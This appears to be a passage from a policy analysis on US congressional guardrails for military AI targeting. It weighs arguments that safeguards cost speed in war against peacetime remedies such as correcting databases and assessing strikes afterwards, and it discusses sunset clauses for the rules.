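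The hearing has had no visible effect on law or policy so far. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to set these guardrails.

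The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Negotiators worked from a June Senate draft and a July House bill, both of which predate the hearing. The AI clauses in those texts show what each chamber wanted, but a clause binds the Pentagon only if it is in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

### Do safeguards give speed to the enemy?

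In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth makes the opposing case that "speed wins" and accepts imperfect AI as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired air force lieutenant general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. A staff that stops to examine every record while Chinese missiles are hitting its airfields may lose the aircraft it meant to send.

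An enemy could also exploit the safeguards, for example by building playgrounds beside military buildings if a playground there would pause a strike. A second look may not show what such a building is for, and the chance to strike may pass in the meantime.

These are good arguments against applying the same stop to every target, but much weaker ones against remedies that take no time during a fight, such as correcting databases in peacetime, training with false records and assessing strikes afterwards. When a launcher is about to fire, the commander may reasonably accept more doubt. The law allows for that because it requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

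Speed also has to serve a purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a model of war built around efficiency can lead armies to disregard whether their actions work. A strike on the wrong target uses a missile and a crew's time without weakening the enemy, and it can kill civilians. A force is still bound by the law even if its opponent holds the law in contempt.

William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the air force, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. If the Pentagon had kept records of both, lawmakers could then compare the delays the rules had caused with the errors the rules had helped catch.
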